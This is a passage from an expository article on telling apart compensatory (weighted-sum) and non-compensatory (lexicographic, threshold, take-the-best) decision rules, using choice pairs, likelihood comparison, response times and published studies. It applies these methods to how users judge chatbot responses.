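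Linear weights work better when the trade-off is curved. Suppose the best available responses lie on a quarter circle, where the squares of the accuracy and helpfulness scores add up to 100. Weighting accuracy and helpfulness in the ratio 0.577 to 1 then selects accuracy 5 and helpfulness 8.7, which is what the user wants. On a harder question, the best responses might lie on a smaller circle, where the squares add up to 64. The same weights now select accuracy 4 and helpfulness 6.9, which the user rejects, although a response with accuracy 5 and helpfulness 6.2 is available.

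## How to tell which rule produced a set of choices

A user who refuses inaccurate responses and a user who trades accuracy for brevity can have similar fitted weights, so an analyst can't tell them apart from the weights alone. Psychologists instead list a few candidate rules, collect choices between options where those rules lead to different choices, and calculate how probable the observed choices are under each rule.

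### Pairs that separate the rules

Suppose an analyst wants to know which of three rules a chatbot user follows:

- accuracy first, with brevity only breaking ties;
- a floor of 5 on accuracy, with weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for brevity among the responses that pass;
- the same weights with no floor.

Most pairs don't distinguish the three rules, because all three lead to the same choice. The first two pairs below, with accuracy written before brevity, are enough to tell the rules apart.

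| Pair | More accurate response | Briefer response | Accuracy first | Floor, then weights | Weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 1) | (7, 10) | More accurate | Briefer | Briefer |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (4, 10) | More accurate | More accurate | Briefer |
| 3 | (10, 3) | (5, 6) | More accurate | More accurate | More accurate |

In both pair 1 and pair 2, one response scores one point higher on accuracy and the other scores nine points higher on brevity. If a user reliably chooses the briefer response in pair 1 and the more accurate one in pair 2, the analyst can rule out every weighted sum of these scores without estimating any weights.

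Pair 3 is included because a user who cares only about brevity would answer the first two pairs as a weigher does. The weighted scores differ by 1.75 in all three pairs so that a weigher has the same error rate in each. Under the logistic choice model, a weigher takes the higher-scoring response 85 percent of the time.

These pairs distinguish only between the rules the analyst thought of. A user who ignores accuracy gaps of 1 point and then chooses by brevity would give the same answers as the weigher. Two more pairs distinguish that user, who prefers (7, 6) to (8, 5) but (8, 1) to (6, 10). No weigher could make both choices, because the first requires a point of brevity to be worth more than a point of accuracy, and the second requires a point of accuracy to be worth more than 4.5 points of brevity.

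A user whose weight on accuracy is more than nine times the weight on brevity will make the same choices as an accuracy-first user in all three pairs. Replacing pair 1 with (8, 0) against (7, 10) extends the test to a ratio of ten. Above that ratio, the two rules agree on every pair of whole-number scores.

The analyst also needs to find the floor, and can do this by lowering both accuracy scores in pair 1 one point at a time. A user with a floor of 5 will choose the briefer response until the scores reach 5 and 4, then switch to the more accurate one, while a user with a floor of 6 will switch one step earlier. Once both responses fall below the floor, the rule makes no prediction, so the analyst should leave those choices out.

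One answer per pair isn't enough, because people make mistakes. If a user who applies a floor errs 15 percent of the time and sees five versions of pair 2, there is a 2.7 percent chance that most of the answers will point to weights without a floor. With twenty versions, the chance that at least half will is about 0.02 percent. The versions should use different questions and wording, so that the user can't repeat a remembered answer.

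### Comparing the likelihoods

Arndt Bröder and a colleague, Schiffer, proposed a way of scoring the candidates in 2003, now known as outcome-based strategy classification. As Glöckner explains in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (2009), it compares the probability of a person's choices under each rule, assuming a constant error rate. If a person departs from a rule's predictions in $k$ of $n$ choices, the likelihood of that rule is

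$$L = \varepsilon^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a slip. The value that makes the choices most probable is simply $k/n$.

Suppose a user sees 20 versions of each pair and chooses the more accurate response 6 times in pair 1, 17 times in pair 2 and 18 times in pair 3.

| Rule | Departures out of 60 | Error rate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, then weights | 11 | 18% | −28.6 |
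| Accuracy first | 19 | 32% | −37.5 |
| Weights only | 25 | 42% | −40.8 |
| Guessing | | 50% | −41.6 |

The floor rule makes these choices about 7,000 times as probable as the accuracy-first rule does. The comparison is fair because each of the three rules has one adjustable number, the error rate. If the analyst had also fitted the weights or the position of the floor to the same choices, the more flexible rule would have had an advantage. Analysts often correct for this by choosing the rule with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is $-2\ln L$ plus a penalty of $\ln n$ for each fitted number.

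Some people should not be assigned a rule. In *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, Platzer and Bröder (2012) treated participants as guessers if their best-fitting rule had an error rate of 40 percent or more, and left them unclassified if two rules fitted equally well. Nine of the 67 participants were in one of these two groups.

The participants memorised what ten murder suspects were wearing, then made 53 choices about which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. They could judge how much a garment counted by how many witnesses agreed on it. Some pairs helped show which rule a participant was using. In one pair, the first suspect wore only the garment reported by the most witnesses, and the second wore the remaining three. Someone using take-the-best would pick the first suspect, while someone counting garments would pick the second.

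Platzer and Bröder found that participants' choice of rule depended on which garments were most noticeable. When participants saw pictures and the most informative garment was also the most noticeable, 12 of 17 used take-the-best. When the least informative garment was the most noticeable, only 5 of 17 did. The researchers suspected that some people in the second group might be following the most noticeable garment, so they added that rule to the candidates, but it was not the best fit for anyone.

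Comparing a list of rules always identifies the best one on the list, even if the right one is missing. In *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, Moshagen and Hilbig (2011) criticise researchers for not checking whether the winning rule fits the choices at all, and for treating every departure from it as random. Counting how often a rule predicts the choice correctly has both problems.

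Suppose one user takes the more accurate response 14, 14 and 13 times in the three pairs, and another takes it 1, 20 and 20 times. Both match the accuracy-first rule in 41 of 60 choices. The first user slips at about the same rate in every pair, but the second makes all 19 departures in pair 1 and is almost certainly applying a floor. If the analyst hadn't included the floor rule, accuracy first would have matched more of the second user's choices than the weighted sum, 41 to 39.

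A test of absolute fit detects this. The analyst compares the rule with a model that allows a separate rate for each pair, and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. With three pairs and one error rate, a result above 5.99 is significant at the 5 percent level. The first user scores 0.15 and the second 67. The user in the table scores 2.8 under the floor rule, so the analyst can keep that classification.

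The last step is to predict choices between new pairs that were not used in the classification. More versions of the same three pairs would only show that the user answers them consistently. With (7, 2) against (6, 9), the floor rule predicts the briefer response, while the accuracy-first rule predicts the other. With (6, 0) against (3, 10), the floor rule predicts the more accurate response, while weights alone predict the briefer one.

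### When the weights are unknown

In the murder task, the experimenters told people how much each garment counted. Users of a chatbot each have their own priorities, so the analyst has to estimate those priorities along with the rule. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (Banavar and Bansak, 2026) does this for political choices, such as which of two immigrants to admit or which climate policy to adopt. On each of three topics, each person made 30 choices between options described by yes/no attributes. A Bayesian model estimated the person's weights and the probability of each of four strategies: weighing, counting favourable attributes, take-the-best and guessing.

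Banavar and Bansak tested the model on simulated people whose strategy they knew. It usually classified weighers with very uneven weights as using take-the-best, and weighers with equal weights as counting. They argue that this is acceptable if the aim is to describe behaviour, because the strategies predict the same choices. This holds for prediction, at least until an attribute gets a finer scale. More worryingly, the model classified most simulated coin-flippers as counting, so some people with that label may not have been paying attention.

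A classification may not carry over to other choices either. Fewer people were classified as using take-the-best when two options could share the same value on an attribute. Most people's best-fitting strategy also changed from one topic to another. Someone who puts accuracy first in medical answers may not do so in holiday plans, so the held-out pairs should cover every kind of question the system will use the result for.

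### One random attribute at a time

Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, show how closely choices made by a non-compensatory rule can resemble those made by a weighted sum. They simulated people choosing between two job candidates, each scored from 1 to 9 on three attributes with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Some simulated people added up the weighted scores, with random error. The others picked one attribute at random, with probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and chose the candidate who scored higher on it.

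Logistic regression gave nearly the same relative weights for both groups, and the same happened with four and five attributes. The people who looked at only one attribute per choice used the first attribute half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth of the time. They never traded one attribute off against another, but the regression averages over choices, so its relative weights reflect how often they used each attribute.

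The simulated people could still be told apart from real people because they chose the candidate with the higher weighted sum less often. They did so 73 percent of the time with three attributes, 69 percent with four and 67 percent with five, compared with about 85 percent for real people in such tasks. Atun and colleagues therefore added a rule that if the two candidates differ by less than a minimum gap on the attribute drawn, the simulated person draws another. With a minimum gap of 3 points, the figures rose to 83, 80 and 77 percent.

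They then applied a common shortcut for classifying people, looking only at choices where take-the-best and the weighted sum disagree and checking which one the person follows more often. It wrongly classified the simulated people with a minimum gap as weighing in 85, 79 and 74 percent of cases with three, four and five attributes, respectively. When take-the-best and the weighted sum disagree, the gap on the most important attribute is usually small, since a large gap would have decided the weighted sum as well. The minimum-gap rule skips small gaps, so it tends to choose the same option as the weighted sum.

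Comparing likelihoods worked better. Atun and colleagues fitted four models to simulated data and compared them by BIC. They recognised the minimum-gap rule 80 percent of the time and mistook it for weighing 16 percent of the time. For real participants who seemed to be weighing, however, the minimum-gap and weighing models fitted too similarly to classify individuals.

Response times offered a way out. Consider two choices between candidates A and B:

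| | Attribute 1 (weight 3) | Attribute 2 (weight 2) | Attribute 3 (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A 8, B 2 | A 2, B 8 | A 2, B 6 |
| Second choice | A 6, B 4 | A 4, B 6 | A 2, B 2 |

A's weighted average is a third of a point higher in both choices, so someone who weighs the attributes should find them equally hard. Someone who looks at one attribute will see a gap of 4 or 6 points in the first choice but at most 2 in the second, and should therefore be faster in the first if large gaps are quicker to judge. Someone who requires a minimum gap should be faster still, because the first attribute drawn will usually have a large enough gap.

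Atun and colleagues define polarization as the range of the gaps across attributes. In their simulations, the correlation between polarization and response time was −0.18 for people who used one random attribute and 0.01 for weighers.

Fifty-four people in Paris then made 450 choices each, with a few seconds allowed per choice. They took 1.5 seconds on average and chose the candidate with the higher weighted sum 84 percent of the time. The shortcut classified roughly two thirds of them as weighers, and between a quarter and a half of those, depending on the number of attributes, were too accurate for any version of the one-attribute rule. Among the other 21 to 28 apparent weighers, the correlation between polarization and response time averaged 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 with three, four and five attributes. The data favoured no correlation by factors of about 5 to 8. People also became less confident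 as polarization rose, although a one-attribute rule should make them more confident. A second experiment with 63 people in another country again found no negative correlation.

The evidence that these people were weighing the attributes is strong, though it comes from a task that made weighing easy. The experimenters stated the weights, showed all the scores in a table, and told people after each choice whether they had picked the candidate with the higher weighted sum. Atun and colleagues contrast this with a 2007 experiment by Bergert and Nosofsky, in which people had to learn from feedback which features meant an insect was poisonous. In that experiment, both choices and response times supported a one-attribute rule. Judging chatbot responses differs from both tasks because users get neither weights nor a right answer. They also have to read the responses first, and the time this takes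 would probably hide response-time differences of a few tenths of a second.

Speed alone doesn't reliably identify the rule someone used. In the murder task, people classified as using take-the-best were generally faster than those who combined several cues, but slower when the garments they had to ignore were the most noticeable. In the Paris experiment, the take-the-best group was no faster than the weighers. They also became slower and less confident when the less important attributes favoured the other candidate, so they had evidently noticed attributes that didn't decide their choices.

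### Watching people choose

Process tracing is an attempt to observe the decision directly. The most common tool is an information board, a table on a screen with its values hidden in boxes. The person clicks on a box to see its value, and the software records the order of the clicks. Opening every accuracy box and then stopping suggests that accuracy comes first, while opening the boxes one response at a time suggests a weighted sum.

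An information board can influence the behaviour it records. Ettlin and colleagues report that people compare options attribute by attribute more often when the attributes are in rows than when they are in columns, probably because of their reading direction. In an earlier experiment by Bettman and Kakkar, people who got one booklet per brand searched mostly by brand, and those who got one booklet per attribute searched mostly by attribute. Getting information by clicking also takes more effort, which encourages shortcuts. Atun and colleagues cite work by Glöckner and Betsch in which people who could see everything at once combined all the information in about a second and a half.

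Eye tracking removes the need to click, but where people look doesn't show for certain which information they used or ignored. Ettlin and colleagues describe a study in which people copied a pattern of blocks. When the experimenters moved the original pattern further away, people looked at it less and relied more on memory. Similarly, a user who looks at a response's length only once may be ignoring it or may remember it.

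Researchers can also ask people to think aloud as they choose, or to say afterwards what mattered to them. These reports can reveal a rule that the analyst hadn't considered, such as checking the citations before anything else, but they are less reliable on how much each attribute counted. Banavar and Bansak asked people to rate how much weight they had put on each attribute. The choices often implied that a person had put either great weight on an attribute or almost none, but the ratings didn't show this sharp division.

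Stated cut-offs are the easiest evidence to collect, because one question can locate a cut-off that would otherwise take dozens of choices to find. But people can overstate their requirements, so the analyst should use the answer to design a test. If a user claims never to accept an accuracy score below 5, the analyst can offer a choice between a response that scores 4 on accuracy and 10 on everything else, and one that scores 5 on accuracy and poorly on the rest. If the user chooses the first response, 5 is not a strict cut-off for them.

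### How close a linear model is to a lexicographic one

Often the analyst has only old data and a linear model already fitted to them. Giesen and colleagues developed a way to measure how close such a model is to a strict lexicographic rule. The model ranks every possible option by its score. Each order of the attributes also gives a lexicographic ranking of the same options, and with five attributes there are 120 such orders. One of their measures, Spearman's footrule, adds up how many places each option moves between the model's ranking and a lexicographic one. The lexicographic ranking with the smallest total is the nearest to the model's.

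Suppose accuracy can be 0, 1 or 2 and brevity 0 or 1, and the model gives 2 points for each unit of accuracy and 3 for brevity. Writing each response as (accuracy, brevity), the model's ranking is (2, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0). The accuracy-first ranking swaps the second response with the third and the fourth with the fifth. Four responses move one place each, so its distance from the model's ranking is 4. The brevity-first ranking swaps only (2, 0) and (0, 1), so it is closer, at a distance of 2. Ranking the attributes by the most points each can add would instead put accuracy first, by 4 points to 3.

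To judge whether a distance is small, Giesen and colleagues generated 4,000 random linear models with the same attributes and levels, and measured how far each was from its nearest lexicographic ranking. They did this for two sets of data. In the first, people compared computer-generated images of an engine or a foot, which varied in five respects such as colour scheme and viewpoint, and chose the one that showed more detail or looked better. In the second, about 70 representatives of IT consulting firms compared two job candidates by their scores on five skills, and chose the one with better prospects.

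The image models were unusually close to lexicographic. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the random models were closer than the model of which engine image looked better. The job candidate model showed no strong tendency to be lexicographic. Giesen and colleagues then replaced each linear model with its nearest lexicographic one and counted correct predictions on held-out choices.

| Task | Linear model | Nearest lexicographic model |
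|---|---|---|
| Engine, more detail | 83.4% | 81.8% |
| Engine, better looking | 75.2% | 71.9% |
| Foot, more detail | 70.9% | 69.2% |
| Foot, better looking | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Job candidates | 79.6% | 71.7% |

The loss from switching to a lexicographic rule was less than 2 points when people judged the images on detail, 3 to 5 points when they judged them on looks, and 8 points for the job candidates. An analyst could therefore use the simpler rule for the images with little loss.

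The method measures the fitted model, which may be a poor guide to how individuals choose. Giesen and colleagues fitted one model to each set of choices, and pooling people's choices can hide strict priorities. If a third of the consultants looked only at soft skills, a third only at programming and a third only at architecture, the pooled weights would be fairly even and the model would seem far from lexicographic. A small distance from a lexicographic model doesn't prove that anyone ignored the lesser attributes either, because steep weights would also produce one.

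### Warning signs in an ordinary fit

Even without diagnostic pairs, an ordinary logistic regression can give some hints that the user isn't weighing. Each hint also has an innocent explanation.

Errors on conflict pairs, where each response leads on one attribute, are the easiest to misread. All of the linear model's errors for the user who ignored small accuracy gaps were on such pairs, but a user who weighs both attributes also makes most errors there. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25 and gaps of 2 points on each attribute, such a user picks the lower-scoring response 38 percent of the time on a conflict pair, and 18 percent of the time when the other response leads on both attributes. The analyst should compare the number of errors with the number the model predicts. If the model gives its predictions a 95 percent probability on a group of conflict pairs and a third of them are wrong, random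 slips are a poor explanation.

A floor makes the win rate jump at the lowest acceptable score. If responses with an accuracy of 5 win about as often as those with 6 or 7, but those with 4 almost never win, the user may be rejecting everything below 5. The jump may also come from how raters use the scale. For example, they may give 4 or less to any response with a factual error and use the higher scores to grade polish. A drop from 5 to 4 is then a much bigger loss of accuracy than a drop from 6 to 5, and a weighted sum of rescaled scores may fit the choices well. Asking the raters how they used the scale should settle which explanation is right.

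If the weights shift when the pool of responses changes, the user may be applying a threshold, because the linear weights that best fit a threshold rule depend on the gaps between the responses she sees. But if all the weights rise or fall by the same factor, she may only have become more or less consistent. Even a change in their ratio can have a cause other than a threshold, such as an attribute missing from the model. Suppose the user likes citations, the longer responses in the new pool cite more sources, and the model has no attribute for sources. The weight on brevity will fall even though she values brevity as much as before.

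If the weight on accuracy keeps growing as the analyst relaxes the penalty on large weights, the user may always put accuracy first. She may also trade accuracy for brevity at a constant rate but never see a pair with enough extra brevity to change her choice. For example, if she would give up one point of accuracy for five points of brevity, but could never gain more than three per point, she will choose the more accurate response every time. A few pairs in which the less accurate response is much briefer will distinguish the two explanations.

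Cycles can easily arise by chance, even though they seem like the strongest evidence against a fixed score, which cannot produce them. If a user finds three responses equally good and picks at random in each of the three pairs, the answers will form a cycle one time in four. Pooling choices from several people can also create a cycle when each person is consistent. Tversky's evidence of cycles in repeated choices has been disputed, and Atun and colleagues point to later reappraisals of that literature. An analyst who finds a cycle should therefore repeat each pair with the same person. If the user were indifferent and saw each pair 20 times, the chance of a cycle in which each winner was chosen at least 15 times would be less than 2 in 100,000.

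## How often people use such rules in ordinary choices

Published estimates of the share of people who use non-compensatory rules range from under a third to more than nine in ten. The studies cover different people and choices, but a good part of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count as using a rule.

Most of the high figures come from research on shopping. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) reviews 132 articles and lists results for cars, cameras, phones and other products. Lower figures come from timed experiments by Brusovansky and colleagues and by Atun and colleagues, in which people chose between two job candidates. *Democrats and Republicans choose solar panels in very similar ways* (Johnson and Reimer, 2024) covers a household decision.

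| Study | Task and people | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and Jedidi | 69 MBA students rated 16 laptops | Lexicographic, unless a linear model fitted significantly better | 67% lexicographic, including 20% the standard rule; 33% linear |
| Brusovansky and colleagues | Timed choices between two job candidates | Weighted sum against take-the-best | About 60% weighed |
| Atun and colleagues, Paris | Same task, 54 people | Same | 69%, 69% and 63% weighed, with 3, 4 and 5 attributes |
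| Atun and colleagues, second country | Same task, 63 people | Same | 51% and 40% weighed, with 3 and 4 attributes |
| Johnson and Reimer | 363 people accepted or refused 48 offers of solar panels | A rule had to predict at least 75% of a person's choices | 28% take-the-best, 26% weighted sum, 16% equal weights, 55% none |
| Hauser and colleagues, cars | People sorted 100 cars into those they would and wouldn't consider | Judges watched videos of the sorting | 76% used a simple rule |
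| Hauser and colleagues, cameras | People chose from sets of six | A statistical model inferred a screening stage | 92% probably screened by a non-compensatory rule |
| Hauser and colleagues, smartphones | People evaluated phones | Lexicographic rule against a weighted sum | 56% lexicographic |

### What the percentages count

In the laptop survey, the share of students classified as lexicographic depended heavily on which rules the researchers considered. Kohli and Jedidi described each laptop by its price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. They classified only 14 of the 69 students as using the standard lexicographic rule. Another 28 fit a lexicographic order once the researchers merged levels that a student treated as equal, and four more fit once the order could switch back and forth between attributes. Including these variants raises the lexicographic share from one in five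 to two in three.

The method of assigning students to groups also favored lexicographic rules. Sixteen laptops form 120 pairs. If a linear model ordered 116 of them correctly, a lexicographic rule that ordered 109 correctly would not be significantly worse at the 5 percent level, and Kohli and Jedidi used a stricter level because they ran several tests. They argue that since a linear model can reproduce any of these rules, it should fit better only if the student makes trade-offs. They also report that the procedure distinguished the models well in simulations. Even so, a student who occasionally traded memory for price could easily end up in the lexicographic group.

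The comparison with a weighted sum also depends on which weights the researchers allow. Some cap the weights so that the sum can't imitate a lexicographic rule, typically letting no attribute count more than four times as much as any other. In the smartphone study, the lexicographic rule predicted better than a capped sum but only as well as an uncapped one. Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern in much of the literature. There are exceptions. In *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019) report that lexicographic rules predicted people's choices of tablets substantially better than a logistic choice model.

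In the solar-panel survey, the largest group fitted no rule. Johnson and Reimer took each person's priorities from their own importance ratings and rankings, rather than estimating them from the choices. On average, take-the-best predicted 64 percent of choices, the weighted sum 65 percent and equal weights 62 percent. Only 162 people had a rule that predicted at least 75 percent of their choices, and many of them had more than one.

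The 201 unclassified people may well have followed a rule based on attributes that the models left out. They gave more importance to the size and age of the house than the others did, and 50 participants wrote that they considered the weather or the location. The share classified as using take-the-best is also uncertain. Johnson and Reimer scored every solar offer as worse than ordinary electricity on upfront cost, so take-the-best predicted that anyone who ranked this cost first would refuse all 48 offers. Someone who ranked it first but refused them all for another reason, such as finding solar panels ugly, would fit that prediction equally well.

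The job-candidate experiments had the opposite problem, since they classified everyone as either a weigher or a user of take-the-best. When the two rules disagreed, people in Paris chose according to the weighted sum only 62 percent of the time with three attributes, 57 percent with four and 56 percent with five. Many of them were therefore close to the dividing line, and the test can also classify simulated people who use one random attribute at a time as weighers. People tended to keep the same label as the number of attributes changed, so the labels did have some meaning. But with four attributes, the share of weighers was 69 percent in Paris and only 40 percent in the second country, on essentially the same task.

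### Screening and final choice

The high figures for cars and cameras describe how people narrow down a large market. Hauser and colleagues note that the American car market has over 350 brands and variants, and that a typical buyer considers five or six. A quick rule saves far more work in cutting the market down to those few than in choosing among them. In the car-sorting study, 87 percent of people took less than eight seconds per car.

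Many people change their method once the list is short. In a study of air conditioners in the same review, 89 percent of participants screened the options and 67 percent used a two-stage process. The 76 percent figure for cars therefore does not imply that three quarters of people would refuse trade-offs between two finalists.

Screening data also give little evidence of which simple rule a person used. An analyst who sees only which cars someone would consider cannot tell a lexicographic rule with a stopping point from a set of cut-offs.

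Even a small share of people who screen by brand can change a forecast. In a study of handheld navigation devices, average weights favoured Magellan over Garmin, so a weighted sum predicted that a product would gain customers by switching from Garmin to Magellan. In a model with screening rules, brand made no difference to whether 88 percent of people considered a device. The other 12 percent screened by brand, and 82 percent of those wanted Garmin. This model predicted that the switch would lose customers, and it also predicted held-out decisions better.

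The form of the question also matters. A 1988 study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, cited by Kohli and Jedidi, found that people behave more lexicographically when they choose between two options than when they fill in the value that would make the options equally good. A fixed set of weights would produce the same trade-off in both tasks, so it can't explain the difference.

### Choosing a shortcut or taking in everything

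Payne, Bettman and Johnson, and later Gigerenzer, argue that people have a toolbox of strategies and choose one that suits the task. The best evidence is that people switch strategies when the demands of the task change, as they did under time pressure in Payne and colleagues' experiments. Shortcuts also tend to work well in real markets, where attributes are correlated. A car with a large engine usually has plenty of room and poor fuel economy, so a buyer who looks only at the engine also learns something about the other two.

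Take-the-best suits decisions made from memory, because recalling each fact takes effort. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same as in Decisions Under Uncertainty* gives the example of judging whether Milan or Modena has more inhabitants. A person who recalls that Milan is a regional capital and Modena isn't can stop there. The paper cites strong experimental evidence on such decisions.

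Looking at fewer attributes doesn't always take less effort. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, compared take-the-best with counting the cues in favour of each option. People were slower when using take-the-best, and time pressure hurt their performance more. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love attribute this to the effort of ignoring visible information. When they changed the layout to make the decisive cue easier to find, the result reversed.

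Glöckner and Betsch argue that people can integrate everything they see without working through it step by step. In their model, attributes and options form a network and strengthen or weaken one another until one option wins. As evidence, they cite how quickly people chose. They also cite a later finding that is harder to explain with the toolbox view, that adding an attribute could speed up decisions if it agreed with the rest of the information. People adding up attributes one at a time should have taken longer, and those stopping at the first decisive attribute should have been no faster. Glöckner and Betsch therefore argue that people took shortcuts in Payne and colleagues' experiments because using an information board took effort.

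More time to think does not seem to make people switch to step-by-step rules either. *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* compared people in a quick condition (5.6 seconds on average) with people in a deliberate condition (9.2 seconds). The network model matched 91 percent of the quick choices and 95 percent of the deliberate ones. Participants answered correctly 89 percent of the time, so any model that usually gives the correct answer would match most of their choices. The high percentages are therefore weaker evidence than the fact that the match did not drop when people took longer.

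People may fail to weigh information correctly even when they can see all of it. In *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task*, Rydzewska, Nielek and colleagues (2024) showed 149 Polish adults tables comparing three washing machines on six attributes, such as water use in litres and noise in decibels. One to six plus signs marked the importance of each attribute. In a quarter of the tasks, only a weighted sum led to the right machine. People aged 19 to 30 chose it 52 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those aged 42 to 53 and 33 percent for those aged 65 to 76.

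Guessing among three machines would also produce the older group's 33 percent, whereas a person who always used take-the-best or always counted the best values would have got none of these tasks right. The older group might have guessed throughout, or weighed the attributes in a third of the tasks and used shortcuts in the rest. Every age group spent longer on the harder tasks, so people evidently noticed the difficulty. Those with better visual memory did better at all ages. Earlier experiments by Mata and colleagues did classify strategies and found that older adults relied more on simple ones, though participants there had only limited access to the information.

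Bergert and Nosofsky's insect experiment, which supported a one-attribute rule, also differs from the job-candidate task in its training. Atun and colleagues point out that its participants trained only on examples where take-the-best and the weighted sum agreed. They had never seen their best single cue lead to a wrong answer, so they had little reason to learn the others.

Lee and Cummins proposed that one process produces both take-the-best and weighted-sum choices. A person examines cues in order of importance, adds up the evidence, and stops when one option has a large enough lead. Suppose three cues are worth 4, 3 and 2 points, the first favours option A, and the other two favour option B. Someone who stops at a lead of 4 points chooses A after the first cue, as take-the-best does. Someone who wants a lead of 5 never reaches it, so they examine all three cues and choose B by 5 points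 to 4, as a weighted sum does.

If this is right, people who use take-the-best should be faster, but in the job-candidate experiments they were not. When the most important attribute and the weighted sum favor different options, choices that follow the attribute should also be quicker than choices that follow the sum. Atun and colleagues found this only among the take-the-best group in Paris. They suggest that this group may consider the attributes one at a time, while weighers consider them all at once. A single process might still explain some people's choices, but it does not explain the split between the two groups.

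### People who never trade one attribute away

To put a money value on goods such as cleaner water or a shorter train journey, researchers survey people about which of several options they would choose at different prices. From these choices, they work out how much money people would give up for an improvement. They can't work out this amount for someone who always chooses the cleanest water, whatever the price. Researchers call this person a non-trader, but someone who is willing to trade can also make the same choices.

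One student in the laptop survey put all eight computers with a 300 MHz processor above all eight with a 266 MHz processor. The student even preferred a faster Dell with 32 MB of memory at $2,895 to a slower one with 96 MB at $1,999, although their hard drives were the same size. The student may have been unwilling to give up speed for anything, or may simply have valued the faster processor more than the extra memory and $896, the largest saving on offer. Including a much cheaper slow computer would settle the question, provided people believed the price.

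A short survey can also make someone who weighs price against speed look like a non-trader. Suppose that, at the prices and speeds offered, this person picks the faster computer 90 percent of the time. The chance of picking it every time is 43 percent in a survey with eight choices and 4 percent in one with thirty.

Fatigue has a similar effect, because looking at one attribute is an easy way to finish a long questionnaire. Researchers can detect this by repeating some of the early choices near the end. If a person made trade-offs at first and stopped later, tiredness is a better explanation than a principled refusal to make them. Researchers can also move the attribute elsewhere on the page and see whether the person still chooses by it.

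The usual checks for careless answers don't solve the problem. Rydzewska and colleagues removed people who got fewer than 70 percent of the easiest tasks right and also answered faster than average. This is a sensible way to catch random clicking, but a tired person who looks only at the most important attribute would pass, because every simple rule gives the right answer in those easy tasks.

When people are asked directly what they would refuse, their answers can be unreliable. Some product surveys let respondents mark certain levels of a feature as unacceptable, and Hauser and colleagues report that respondents then chose products with those levels. Swait, in a 2001 study of rental cars, therefore treated stated cut-offs as soft, so that missing one lowered a car's score but did not rule it out. This improved the model's fit to the choices.

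More natural questions seem to work better. Ding and colleagues asked people to write to a friend who would buy a mobile phone for them. One person in Hong Kong set a budget of about $2,000 and wanted a camera of at least 1.0 megapixel, but merely preferred a sliding or rotating design. The rules in these messages predicted people's decisions three weeks later about as well as rules inferred from their earlier decisions. Some newer surveys also enter respondents in a lottery where the product they could win depends on their answers, which gives them a reason not to claim limits they don't have.

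### Thresholds and points in kidney allocation

People may have stronger reasons to refuse trade-offs when lives are at stake. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants explained which facts about a patient should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs. The patients differed in expected years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and serious crimes.

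Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules to interpret facts about the patients. Four considered time on the waiting list important only once it reached about five years. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and two wanted to count age against patients only if they were much older than the others. Seven ignored small differences in attributes that they otherwise considered relevant. Some participants gave each patient points for favourable attributes and compared the totals.

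Some of these rules allow trade-offs. If a patient gets one point for having dependents and another for a long wait, either can make up for the lack of the other. A participant who used dependents only to break ties would not let them make up for a disadvantage elsewhere. Almost all participants refused to consider race or gender at all, which a weighted sum can represent by giving those attributes zero weight.

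The interviews may have shaped some of the rules. The interviewers told everyone that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and some participants used those figures as their threshold. The interviewers also asked participants to imagine helping a hospital committee write its policy, which encourages people to state general rules. Four participants changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the kinds of reasons people give than of how many people would follow each rule consistently.

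### Using these results for another task

People probably screen more when they face many options, and weigh more when they compare two options whose attributes are all visible and easy to read. People are also likely to differ from one another. Even in the job-candidate experiments, where everyone received the same weights and feedback, at least a third of participants, and sometimes half or more, made choices that matched take-the-best.

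Hüyük and colleagues cite the laptop survey among their evidence that lexicographic reasoning is common, in support of a model that they also intend for doctors and patients. The survey supports the claim that some people's preferences have this form. But it can't show how many doctors put one treatment goal strictly ahead of another, because its figure of two thirds comes from business students, a particular set of laptops and a generous definition of the rule.

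A rule fitted to a person's choices on one day may not predict their choices on another. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models fitted to the same people's choices about who should receive a kidney made different predictions depending on the session. Cut-offs apply even more narrowly. We can't infer someone's limit for a laptop from their $2,000 limit for a phone, and the phone limit may change when phone prices do.

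For a new task, a small direct study is more informative than an average of the published shares. If an analyst uses well-separated pairs to classify 50 randomly chosen users, the margin of error on the share of non-compensatory users is at most about 14 percentage points, not counting misclassification. Published shares for other tasks differ by far more than that.

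## How often people use such rules when judging AI outputs

Several studies from 2026 measured what people reward in AI responses, but they offer only indirect evidence about the rules people use. They did not test whether individuals put one attribute first, apply cut-offs or eliminate responses feature by feature, so they give no percentage to compare with the two thirds of laptop raters whom Kohli and Jedidi classified as lexicographic.

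Responses are also harder to judge than laptops, because a buyer can read a laptop's price, but a user has to work out whether an answer is accurate and may get this wrong. Someone who puts accuracy first can therefore choose the less accurate response by mistake, even if they wouldn't trade accuracy for anything.

### When the wrong answer wins

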